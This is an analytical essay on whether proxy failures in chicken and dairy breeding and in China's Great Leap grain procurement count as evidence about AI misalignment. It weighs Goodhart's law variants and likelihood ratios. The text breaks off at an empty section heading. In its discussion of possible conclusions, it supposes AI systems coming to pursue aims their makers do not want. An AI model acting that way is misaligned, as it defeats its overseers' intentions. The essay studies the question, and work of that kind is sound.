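# Are historical proxy failures in farming and planning good evidence about AI misalignment?

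## What is the argument from past failures to AI, and what would make it good evidence?

A proxy failure happens when people push harder on a measurable stand-in for what they want and end up with less of what they want. Economists, management scholars and biologists have described such failures for decades, and writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) cite them as a warning about powerful AI.

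Poultry breeders selected meat chickens for fast growth over many generations. Many of the resulting birds are too heavy for their own legs, and some cannot walk. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials falsely reported meeting enormous grain quotas, and the state took grain based on the reported harvests. Output collapsed, and famine followed. *Thinking about The Great Leap Forward*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, puts the death toll at between 30 and 45 million people.

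### The argument, step by step

Writers often move quickly from such cases to AI. In *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Bloom and Nesov tell the story of a Soviet factory that made many tiny shoes because planners graded it on the number it produced. They then warn against letting a powerful AI optimise a proxy for what humans care about. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) moves from school tests and rat bounties to the systems that YouTube and Facebook use to choose what to show people. *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares humanity to domesticated chickens. In its account, domestication suited chickens for as long as farmers had to let them live more or less as chickens, and people may be in a similar period now.

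Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In the past cases, people pushed hard on a measured target.
2. The target left out something that mattered, to them or to somebody else.
3. The pushing did serious damage to what the target left out.
4. The damage came from the pushing and the omission together, not from some peculiarity of chickens, planners or the period.
5. Developers build AI systems by pushing hard on measured targets, and those targets leave things out too.
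6. A more powerful system pushes harder.
7. So expect the same of powerful AI.

Premises 1 to 3 are historical claims that historians can check case by case. Premise 4 is a causal claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. No single case can establish it, because other features of that case might have done the damage (Maoist politics, say, or the demand for cheap chicken). A range of dissimilar cases is better evidence. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) compares two dozen, from body counts in the Vietnam War to mate choice in animals and the brain's dopamine signals. It proposes that the same mechanism operates in all of them, in which rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that drives the proxy and the goal apart. It adds a condition that quick versions of the argument omit, which is that the proxy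 and the goal diverge only when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure. Premise 4 should therefore read "pushing, omission and no adequate counterweight", and anyone who applies it to AI has to address the counterweights there too.

Premises 5 and 6 are about AI, so farming history is not evidence for or against them. The case for premise 6 is mostly theoretical. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that the problem becomes more likely and more severe as a system becomes more capable.

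This is an argument from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity, and this support comes in degrees. Hardly anyone would deny that the chickens and the famine have some bearing on AI, but people dispute how much, and what exactly "the same" means in line 7.

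### Proxies, principals and objectives

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the thing they want, and a *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf they pursue it. John and colleagues open with an example. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for each dead rat and later one cent for each rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Rats without tails appeared around the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmed rats, now worthless, went free and the rat population surged. The colonial government was the principal, and tails were its proxy for reducing the number of rats.

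Using a measurable proxy was not foolish in itself. *Against Proxy*, a philosophy paper, acknowledges that proxies by definition miss part of what people value, but still finds advantages in using them to make decisions.

The *objective* is whatever a process of selection, planning or training rewards, no matter what its makers say they want. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 paper, describes an American insurance company that hoped for careful work on surgical claims. It gave outstanding employees a 5 percent raise, nearly everyone else 4 percent, and people guilty of gross negligence 3 percent. But an employee with three absences or late arrivals within six months lost the entire 4 or 5 percent. The objective was therefore attendance, which is what the firm got.

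A principal may set an objective that differs from what it wants, either by mistake or knowingly. A *specification error* is a gap between the two that the principal would close if it saw it. The Hanoi bounty looks like one, since no colonial official wanted rat farms. In a *knowing trade-off*, the principal has seen or foreseen the damage and accepted it for the sake of the objective. Kerr describes something close to this when he lists hypocrisy among his four causes of bad reward systems, where the rewarder "may have been getting the desired behavior" all along, whatever the rewarder claimed. His example is judges who campaign on being tough on crime with money that comes largely from defence attorneys. A specification error and a knowing trade-off can look identical from outside, with the same target and the same harm, but they differ in what the principal does, or would do, on learning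 of the harm.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart offered it as a throwaway joke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, after the statistical relationships behind monetary policy had broken down. In a passage reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalled that the breakdown was most severe for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets.

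Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This is a claim about prediction. A collapsed regularity is a nuisance to a central banker, but the outcome the banker cares about may not have got worse. The argument about AI depends on the outcome people care about getting worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes the gap precise with a very small model. Write the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus a discrepancy *ξ*:

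*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Suppose that *ξ* follows a normal bell curve and, to keep the arithmetic easy, that *G* independently follows one with the same spread. Then an option that scores 10 points above average on *M* is, on average, 5 points above average on *G*, and an option that scores 20 above is, on average, 10 above. *M* overstates the gain, but choosing options with higher *M* still raises *G* on average. This is a weak Goodhart's law. Now suppose that *ξ* has a thick tail, so that huge discrepancies are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The options with the very highest *M* then score that high mostly because of *ξ*. If the tail follows a power law and is thicker than the tail of *G*, the paper finds that *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so a higher score in that range predicts a lower *G*. This is a strong Goodhart's law and a proxy failure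 in the full sense.

Whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends on how the errors are distributed at the extremes, where nobody has looked yet, so citing Goodhart's law does not settle the question. John and colleagues are also careful about this, applying "proxy failure" to any divergence between proxy and goal and noting that the divergence is often only partial.

The cases also work in different ways. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In *regressional* failures, choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for noise, as in the bell-curve example. In *extremal* failures, optimizing the measure leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In *causal* failures, someone acts on the measure directly and so breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. In *adversarial* failures, a second party exploits the measure for its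 own aims. The chicken case looks mainly extremal, because growth may well indicate a healthy bird within the range found in an ordinary farmyard but not far outside it. The grain quotas look largely adversarial, because local officials had their own reasons to overstate the harvest. Anyone who treats both cases as instances of a single law has to show that these differences do not matter for AI.

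### Three conclusions that the cases might support

*Misalignment* here means that an AI system pursues something other than what its principal intends. Some writers use the word more widely, for any system whose results are bad for the people or animals it affects, so the same facts can count as misalignment in one sense but not the other. In *Ethical Veganism is Wrong* and the discussion beneath it, Benquo (2025) argued that almost nobody wants to torture broiler chickens on a massive scale, so if it happens anyway, markets and governments must already be badly misaligned with individual human values. A commenter, MichaelStJules, agreed that almost nobody wants this but doubted that it shows such misalignment. He replied that chicken welfare is just not important to the average voter, so the outcome is not far from what people value. On his view, the system serves its principals, who do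 not include the chickens, tolerably well.

"Expect the same of powerful AI" can therefore mean at least three things:

- **Conclusion A:** hard optimisation of an incomplete objective damages what the objective omits.
- **Conclusion B:** the makers of an objective will fail to notice what they omitted.
- **Conclusion C:** an AI system will come to pursue aims that its makers do not want.

Conclusion A is about a process, B is about the people who set it up, and C is about what training produces inside a machine. The chickens are good evidence for A but no evidence for C. Their legs gave way because breeders selected for weight without taking account of legs. The birds had no aims regarding their own growth rate, and nothing in the flock was working against the breeders. The legs would have failed whether every AI system ever built does exactly as its makers intend or every one turns on them.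 Because the failure is equally probable either way, it can't help anyone decide about C.

The grain quotas seem closer to C, since officials did pursue aims that the planners would not have endorsed. But those officials wanted to keep their posts and stay out of trouble before they had a quota, and the quota gave them a reason to lie. Their conduct is therefore poor evidence for C, which says that training will itself instil an unwanted aim. It is more relevant to how bad things get once a principal relies on agents with other aims.

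A can also hold when C does not. If an AI system carried out exactly the trade-off its owner had knowingly chosen, it would damage what the objective omitted, as A predicts, but it would not be misaligned in the narrow sense.

Conclusion A has support that doesn't depend on historical cases. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which human value consists of several attributes and, under certain conditions, every proxy that misses even one of them ends in catastrophe. It also discusses proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human value itself, so including everything that matters may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. For A, the historical cases are mainly useful for testing whether the conditions in such models ever hold in practice. B and C need evidence more than A does.

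### When a case counts as evidence

A case is evidence for a conclusion to the extent that the case is more probable if the conclusion is true than if it is false. The measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*:

P(case | conclusion true) ÷ P(case | conclusion false)

*Likelihood ratio*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the concept with a murder. If Professor Plum would have used poison with probability 25 percent and Mrs White with probability 5 percent, then a death by poison favours Plum by 25 to 5, a ratio of 5. A ratio of 1 means that the finding makes no difference, and the chickens have a ratio of 1 for conclusion C.

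The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* points out that only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not their absolute size, so a rare event and a common one can be equally good evidence. The scale of a disaster does not by itself make it better evidence. Thirty million deaths are a reason to care about the Great Leap Forward, but they raise the ratio only if a disaster of that size is more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

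People tend to overlook the lower half of the ratio, which here is how often the same result would occur without the faulty incentive. Kerr reports that in Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and that 570 of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. These figures alone don't show how much the fees affected the verdicts, because people presumably bring such proceedings mostly against those who already seem incapacitated, and Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee either way. If such a county had found incapacity in 560 of 598 proceedings, the fees would explain very little.

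How a case was found also matters. Someone who searches a century of farming and planning for disasters will find some, whether or not hard optimisation usually ends in disaster. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on a philosophy-of-statistics blog, argues more generally that anyone who hunts long enough for an impressive fit can easily find some hypothesis that the data appear to support. A case counts for more when the search that found it could just as well have found a target that people pursued hard without causing harm.

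The failure also has to have happened, and people would repeat a good story about a foolish bureaucrat whether or not it was true. Bloom and Nesov present the shoe factory as a "story", and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the best-known example, the bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, is only "supposedly" historical.

For cases like these, the likelihood ratio is a rough judgement, not an exact number. Statisticians who take likelihood ratios most seriously want hypotheses that fix a definite probability for the data, and "AI systems will come to pursue unwanted aims" does not. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects this account of evidence altogether. The ratio is useful here mainly because anyone who cites a case has to say what they would have expected to see if they were wrong. Theorists have a similar problem with their models. *Extinction Risks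 from AI* (2024) says that several papers study Goodhart's law, but none directly examines which models would be informative about a version of it extreme enough to cause extinction.

### Two objections and a reply

The first objection is that people knowingly chose these harms for political or commercial reasons. The cases would then show what those people were willing to accept, not what happens when people set an objective with good intentions. The second objection is that people eventually corrected the failures, so if the record is evidence of anything, it is evidence that people will correct AI too. The reply is that a harm somebody chose, and somebody later stopped, still shows how optimisation shuts out those who have no say in the objective, such as chickens or the villagers whose grain the state took.

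## What happened when farm animals were bred for a few measured traits?

Farm animals are probably the best-measured historical case. Geneticists kept some flocks and herds unselected, so they can measure fairly precisely what selection did to the others.

### Breeding as optimisation

A breeder records a trait in many animals, keeps the best scorers as parents, and repeats this with their offspring. The procedure works even if the breeder has no idea how the animal's body produces the trait. When several traits matter, the breeder can combine them in a *selection index*, which is a weighted sum:

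*I* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is an animal's record for one trait, and each *b* is the weight on that trait, usually based on the trait's monetary value. Breeders select animals with a high index, *I*, to reproduce. A trait that nobody records has a weight of zero. The index is therefore the objective, even if the breeder would describe a good cow differently.

For most of the twentieth century, selection indexes covered few traits. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes how breeders concentrated on traits that were easy to record, such as growth, and neglected health and welfare traits that were difficult or expensive to measure. Growth also responds quickly to selection, because much of the variation in it is genetic. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*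 (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that official American evaluations of dairy cattle covered only milk and fat yield until 1977, and that no evaluation of cows' fertility existed until 2003.

Poultry breeders selected almost entirely for body weight at a given age, according to *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998). They could also select much more intensely than cattle breeders because poultry have more offspring. According to the University of Alberta, a hen has about 120 offspring a year and a cock nearly 1,000, whereas a cow may have one calf.

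### Why a trait changes when nobody selects for it

Geneticists have a standard formula for the *correlated response*, which is the change per generation in a trait that the breeder ignores:

*CR* = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *rg* × *σp*₂

- *i* is the intensity of selection, meaning how far the chosen parents are above average on the selected trait, in standard deviations.
- *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of the selected trait and the ignored trait. Heritability is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic differences.
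- *rg* is the genetic correlation between the two traits. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other.
- *σp*₂ is the standard deviation of the ignored trait, as observed in the animals.

Suppose a breeder selects cows only for milk yield and ignores the number of days from calving to the next conception. Rauw and colleagues put the heritability of milk production at about 0.20 to 0.35, and a value of 0.25 gives *h*₁ = 0.5. Fertility is much less heritable. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for the rate at which cows become pregnant, and using the same figure for days to conception gives *h*₂ = 0.2. Rauw and colleagues list estimates of *rg* for milk yield and days to conception from 0.15 to 0.68, so this example uses 0.4. Assume also that the breeder keeps the best fifth of the animals,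 which makes *i* about 1.4, and that days to conception have a standard deviation of 50 days.

*CR* = 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 50 = 2.8 days

Each generation takes 2.8 days longer to conceive than the one before. After ten generations the delay is 28 days, if nothing else changes. The lowest estimate of *rg* would give about 1 day per generation and the highest nearly 5. Individual cows differ by about 50 days for many reasons, so a farmer watching one herd would hardly notice a drift of 2.8 days per generation.

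The formula predicts that ignored traits get worse only if their genetic correlation with the selected trait, *rg*, is unfavourable. They don't change if it is zero, and they improve if it is favourable. A genetic correlation arises because one gene affects both traits, or because separate genes lie close together on a chromosome and animals inherit them together. Neither reason explains why the correlation is so often unfavourable.

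### Resource allocation theory

One explanation is that an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so using more for growth or milk leaves less for everything else. Goddard and Beilharz set out this idea, called *resource allocation theory*, in 1977, and Rauw and colleagues use it to explain the harms they review. In the theory, an animal's evolutionary fitness is the product of its components, while its total resource use is the sum of what each component uses.

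Suppose an animal has 10 units of energy to divide between having more litters and having larger ones, and its total number of offspring is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 offspring, while putting 8 units into more litters and 2 into larger ones gives only 16. Natural selection therefore tends to favor middling values of every trait, but a breeder who selects only for number of litters will prefer the animal with the 8 and 2 split.

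Domestication left animals with spare resources, since they no longer had to search for food or fight off predators. Breeding for production can use up these resources and then draw on the reserves animals keep for infection, heat or other stress. Rauw and colleagues conclude that traits outside the breeding goal will most likely be the first to lose resources.

The immune system is an obvious candidate, because it uses a lot of energy. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) reports that each degree Celsius of fever raises energy use by 7 to 15 percent, depending on the species. It also describes an experiment in which researchers injected wild great tits with sheep red blood cells, which are harmless but provoke an immune response. The birds' resting metabolism rose by nearly 9 percent, and they lost nearly 3 percent of their body mass.

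However, the theory did not do especially well in a direct test. *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs* surveyed selection experiments in several species, and added a study of sheep with a parasite infection, to see whether animals bred to use feed more efficiently had worse health or reproduction. It found "weak evidence for the current allocation framework" and stressed that testable predictions are hard to derive from the theory. Selection for efficiency differs somewhat from selection for output, so this doesn't refute the account of fast-growing chickens. But the theory still deserves some suspicion, because it can explain almost any harm after the fact.

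A fixed energy budget also can't fully explain the problems in chickens, because selection increased how much they eat. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers force-fed chicks from lines bred for high or low body weight. On their first day of life, the low-weight chicks could take 150 percent more than they would eat by choice. The high-weight chicks could not take any more, apparently because they already ate until their guts were full. Their problems may have more to do with their organs. Selection for growth made the heart and lungs smaller relative to the body, while faster growth required more oxygen.

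### Broilers

Chickens bred for meat, called *broilers*, took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and take 5 or 6 now, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. To separate the effect of breeding from that of better feed, researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains together on the same modern diet. Breeders had stopped selecting the first strain in 1957 and the second in 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005. At 56 days, the strains averaged 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams, respectively. These weights show how strongly breeders had selected for growth, but they provide little evidence of how much harm this did to the birds.

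Rauw and colleagues review the best-known comparison showing the damage. It compares a commercial strain from 1991 with a *random-bred* strain from 1957, in which birds had mated without selection.

| At 42 days | 1991 commercial strain | 1957 random-bred strain |
|---|---|---|
| Birds that had died | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Birds with tibial dyschondroplasia | 47.5% | 1.2% |

Tibial dyschondroplasia is a disorder in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone. After the third week, most deaths in the commercial strain came from sudden heart failure, leg problems, or *ascites*, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. The two strains came from different original populations, so some of the gap between them may reflect ancestry.

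Other experiments in the review avoid this difficulty by selecting lines in opposite directions. In one, 17.1 percent of eggs from a high-weight line were defective, compared with 2.4 percent from a low-weight line. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial infection, 11.8 percent of turkeys selected for weight died, compared with 1.6 percent of an unselected control line.

Researchers selected one line of broilers for body weight at six weeks and another for using less feed per kilogram of growth. Either trait could serve as a proxy for a profitable chicken. In the first line, 28 percent of males had severe dyschondroplasia, a leg cartilage disorder, and mortality was 7.4 percent. In the second, the figures were 3 percent and 2.0 percent. Neither target included leg health, but selecting for body weight did far more damage to it. The comparison is relevant to the argument about AI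 because it shows that knowing an objective is incomplete isn't enough to predict how bad the result will be.

Experimental flocks are small and unusual. The main source on ordinary farms is a British survey, *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008). Trained vets visited 176 flocks belonging to five companies that produced over half of Britain's broilers. A few days before slaughter, they scored the walking of about 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). Of these birds, 27.6 percent scored 3 or worse, and 3.3 percent could hardly walk or could not stand. These figures are probably underestimates, because farms had already culled some of the lamest birds and two large companies had declined to take part.

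Birds with a score of 3 can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame birds chose feed containing painkillers and walked better after treatment.

The survey had no unselected flock for comparison, so it can't measure the effect of breeding directly. But the risk factors mostly suggested that faster growth made walking worse. Flocks walked better if they had more hours of darkness, ate whole wheat or got broken feed pellets, and Knowles and colleagues think that all three slow growth. The strain of bird also made a difference. Something about management did too, because one company had 8.5 percent of its birds at a score of 3 or worse on the first visit, while the other four had between 22.7 and 29.7 percent. In Norway, *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens* found an obvious abnormality or worse in 19 percent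 of birds at about 29 days old.

### Fast-growing strains in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies comparing fast-growing birds with slower commercial strains have found more mixed results than older studies did. In 2025, *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal biomechanical imbalance* reported that a disease of the back muscles was most common in a fast-growing strain and absent in a slow one. Extra weight worsened gait in both strains, but not in a third strain that grew at an intermediate rate.

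AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no statistically significant difference in mortality between slower-growing and fast-growing birds, though they had expected the slower-growing birds to die less often. On eight Danish farms, 2.17 percent of the slower-growing Rustic Gold birds died between one week of age and slaughter. For Ross 308, a standard fast-growing strain, 2.31 percent died at low stocking density and 1.92 percent at high density. Vets examined 2,508 of the dead birds and found different diseases in the two strains. About 34 percent of the dead Ross birds had enlarged hearts, compared with 20 percent of the Rustic Gold, and ascites was roughly twice as common in the Ross birds. The Rustic Gold had more kidney disease.

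The mortality result is hard to interpret because the slower-growing birds lived about a week longer, which left more time for deaths to occur. The two strains were also kept on different farms, so a difference between farms could hide or imitate a difference between strains. AL-Saeedi and colleagues cite a recent study in which Ross 308 birds had about twice the risk of dying after the first week as birds of a slower-growing strain.

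Even so, total mortality in these Ross flocks, including the first week, was about 3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the 1991 strain. The Ross birds went to slaughter about eight days younger and lived in different conditions, but the comparison still counts against the view that more growth always means more deaths. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, likewise warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably causes heart failure.

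The evidence on walking has held up better. In October 2026, *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access* reported fewer gait problems at 32 days in slower-growing birds than in Ross 308 birds, even though the Ross birds had either an enriched barn or a covered veranda. Heavier birds walk worse, so the researchers also compared the groups at similar weights. The slower-growing birds still walked better than the Ross birds in the enriched barn, but no longer better than those with a veranda, so housing may offset some of the effect of breeding.

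### The hunger of the breeding birds

The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth and appetite but have to live for 60 to 70 weeks instead of 6 to 8, according to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies on broiler breeder pullet*. If they eat freely, they become obese, and many go lame, develop heart failure or lose fertility. Farmers therefore ration their feed, sometimes by feeding them only every other day.

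The rations are about a third of what the birds would eat by choice, according to Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014) in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (2026) gives a figure as low as 20 to 25 percent while the birds are growing. Dixon and colleagues wanted to measure the hunger without using food as the reward, since the sight and taste of food might make a bird seem hungrier than it was. They put a platform with wood shavings but no food on the far side of a stretch of water. The rationed birds crossed the water to forage there.

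The parents of broiler chickens are hungry if farmers ration their feed and ill if farmers don't. *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation* reports that researchers call this the "Broiler Breeder Paradox". Breeding for faster growth makes it worse. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an assessment by the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), explains that faster-growing broilers have faster-growing parents, which need harsher rationing.

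Rationing also removed a limit on selection. Infertility should have been a strong counterweight of the kind John and colleagues describe, because a bird that cannot breed passes on no genes. But rationing kept very heavy strains fertile enough for breeders to go on selecting them. Similarly, Rauw and colleagues report that male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens and could no longer mate naturally. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and continued selecting for weight.

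### Dairy cows

The dairy evidence has a better control group. Ma and colleagues report that the average yield of American Holsteins rose by 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms of milk a year. Over the same period, cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. Farming changed in many other ways during those forty years, so the national figures alone are weak evidence that breeding caused either change.

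But the University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins without any selection since 1964, alongside a line that it selected for milk under the same management. Yield and fertility stayed flat in the unselected line, while in the selected line yield rose and fertility fell in step with the national averages. This is good evidence that fertility would have stayed about where it was without the selection. Kerr's figures on incapacity hearings in Florida lacked such a comparison.

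Ma and colleagues then compared the two lines' DNA. The regions that had changed under selection contained 198 genes with known roles in fertility. Variants that raised milk yield were more strongly associated with lower pregnancy rates in those regions than across the whole genome. This association is the formula's *rg* at the level of individual genes. Veterinary costs also rose in the selected cows, and Ma and colleagues hypothesize that weaker immunity is the reason.

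Older experiments disagree on the size of the effect. Rauw and colleagues list a 20-year experiment with only 20 cows, after which high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive and controls took 74. In a 17-year experiment with 1,056 Jersey cows, high-yielding cows took 110 days and controls took 99. A third experiment, with 625 Holsteins, found no difference in trend. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* puts the current conception rate of American Holsteins near 35 percent per insemination, after a substantial decline since the late 1950s, and names nutrition and changes in physiology as other likely causes. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that the pregnancy rate has been rising since 2000, partly because breeders began to select for it.

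Some traits that the indexes ignored did not get worse. Genetic studies in Rauw and colleagues' review mostly link higher yield to more mastitis (infection of the udder), ketosis (a metabolic disorder) and leg problems, but to slightly fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs. A 23-year selection experiment found no significant difference in difficult births or retained placentas. Conclusion A, that hard optimisation damages what the objective omits, therefore needs qualifying even in one of its best cases. Selection damaged the omitted traits that conflicted genetically with milk yield, but it did not damage some of the others.

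### Who bore the cost

Falling fertility cost dairy farmers money through more culling, fertility treatments, repeated inseminations and longer gaps between calves, according to *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits*. Broiler deaths also cost farmers money, because a chicken that dies at five weeks has eaten five weeks of feed and brings in no income.

Lameness is harder to classify because it harms producers as well as birds. *Early-life thermal stress and mid-growth light intensity as key environmental predictors* cites estimates that leg disorders account for 15 to 30 percent of production losses, through slower growth, culling and carcasses that inspectors reject. But in the British survey, where 27.6 percent of birds were lame, most of the lame birds (24.3 percent of all birds) had a score of 3, and they were only days from slaughter. A bird like that has usually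 reached a saleable weight, and its price doesn't depend on whether walking hurt, so much of this harm fell only on the bird.

Only the breeding birds suffer from their hunger. If anything, the farmer gains from it, because rationing saves feed and keeps the flock laying fertile eggs.

A harm can cost farmers money without giving them reason to prevent it. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a slow-growing broiler, reaching 2.2 kilograms at 56 days, needs 27 percent more feed energy than a current fast-growing one. Feed is the largest cost in broiler farming. Suppose that fast growth kills an extra 7.5 birds in every hundred, the difference in mortality between the 1991 and 1957 strains. Even if all of them died on the last day, the wasted feed would add only about 8 percent to the feed used per surviving bird. By this rough estimate,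 which counts only feed, a farmer who knew about the extra deaths would still choose the fast-growing strain.

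## What happened when planners steered by output targets?

Unlike breeding targets such as a chicken's weight, targets for people can fail because the people being measured misreport their results. For example, an official can exaggerate a harvest.

People can *game* a measure, which means raising the recorded number without producing more of what it stood for. Residents of Hanoi did this when they farmed rats to collect a bounty on tails. People can also fully meet a measure while damaging something it leaves out, as breeders did when they produced heavier chickens with worse legs. We can tell the two apart by asking what honest people would have done with the same target. Honest rat-catchers would have caught wild rats, and the bounty would have worked much better, but honest breeders would still have produced lame birds. Better inspection can stop gaming, but it wouldn't have helped the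 chickens, because they really were heavier.

### The Great Leap famine

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled the production and distribution of food. Peasants farmed in collectives, ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. The state banned private storage of grain, and each autumn it took part of the harvest to feed the cities, pay for imported equipment and build up reserves. This was called *procurement*.

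Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 vary widely. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite 16.5 million from Coale, 30 million from Banister and 45 million from Dikötter. Most of the dead were peasants.

Meng and colleagues find that the usual account, in which villages starved because officials inflated their harvests and the state took grain accordingly, is only part of the explanation. They first checked whether the countryside as a whole had run out of food. They converted the 1959 harvest into calories, subtracted what the state took, and divided the rest among the rural population, which left about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed 1,871 calories, averaged over all ages, for heavy labour and healthy child development, and 804 to stay alive. The figure of 804 seems very low (they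 scaled it from 900 calories for a grown man), but the countryside had more on average than even the higher requirement.

If the average village had enough, some villages must have had far too little. Death rates did differ much more between provinces than in ordinary years. Oddly, they were higher in the provinces that produced more grain per person, a pattern that appeared only during the famine. Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, but Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population.

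### How procurement worked

Their explanation is the procedure for deciding how much grain each place owed:

1. At the start of the year, the central government set an expected harvest for each province and an amount of grain to deliver. Provinces divided their amounts among prefectures, and prefectures divided theirs among counties.
2. The government based the expected harvest on past harvests. Verifying a harvest often took more than twelve months, so in practice the figures were at least two years old.
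3. The government aimed to take everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed. Productive regions therefore had to deliver a larger share of their harvest.
4. In October and November, collectives delivered the fixed amount, even if that left them with too little to eat.

Let *P* be the actual harvest per person, *E* the expected harvest, and *C* the amount of food the planners meant to leave. The state takes *E* − *C*, so the villagers keep

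*P* − (*E* − *C*) = *C* − (*E* − *P*)

Meng and colleagues call *E* − *P* the *production gap*. When the harvest fell short of the forecast, the state still got its full amount, so villagers had a kilogram less to eat for every kilogram of the shortfall. The plan did include food for the villagers, but the amount was an estimate made before the harvest.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive. One year in five, both harvests are 20 percent smaller than normal. The government knows these odds and sets fixed deliveries that would give each place an equal share of the expected total harvest.

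| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | gets 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, people starve in region A, which grew the most grain. The two farming regions together keep 201 tons, just above the 200 they need, so the average looks safe. Dividing the whole harvest equally would give each place 112 tons, and nobody would starve.

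The example so far assumes honest reports. Suppose instead that officials had overstated past harvests by 10 percent and the auditors had missed it. The government would expect 264 tons from A and about 180 from B, and would raise A's delivery to 116 tons. In a bad year A would keep 84 tons instead of 94. In a normal year it would still keep 134, which is plenty. The false reports make the shortage worse, but a fixed delivery and a poor harvest together cause it. Meng and colleagues also think that false reports added to the damage in the real famine, but that the government would have avoided taking too much if it could have adjusted its demands after the harvest.

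They also point out that local officials had often lied in the other direction, under-reporting harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves. The government campaigned against this for years. A fixed delivery reduced the incentive to lie, because a false report could not change what a village owed that autumn. So the rigidity that led to starvation in region A may have been partly a defence against gaming.

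Meng and colleagues compared provinces between 1954 and 1964 and found that death rates rose with the production gap once harvests fell short of expectations. They then estimated how many people would have died if every province's gap had been zero, and on that basis attributed 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths to the procurement system. The estimate is rough, and it can't separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late.

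The damage done by the system also depended on a bad harvest. Production per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959. Meng and colleagues list several likely reasons, including the diversion of land and labour from farming to industry and the weak incentives of collective farming. The government blamed the weather, and some economists think it did contribute, though later research found nothing very abnormal about the weather in those years.

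### Officials' careers

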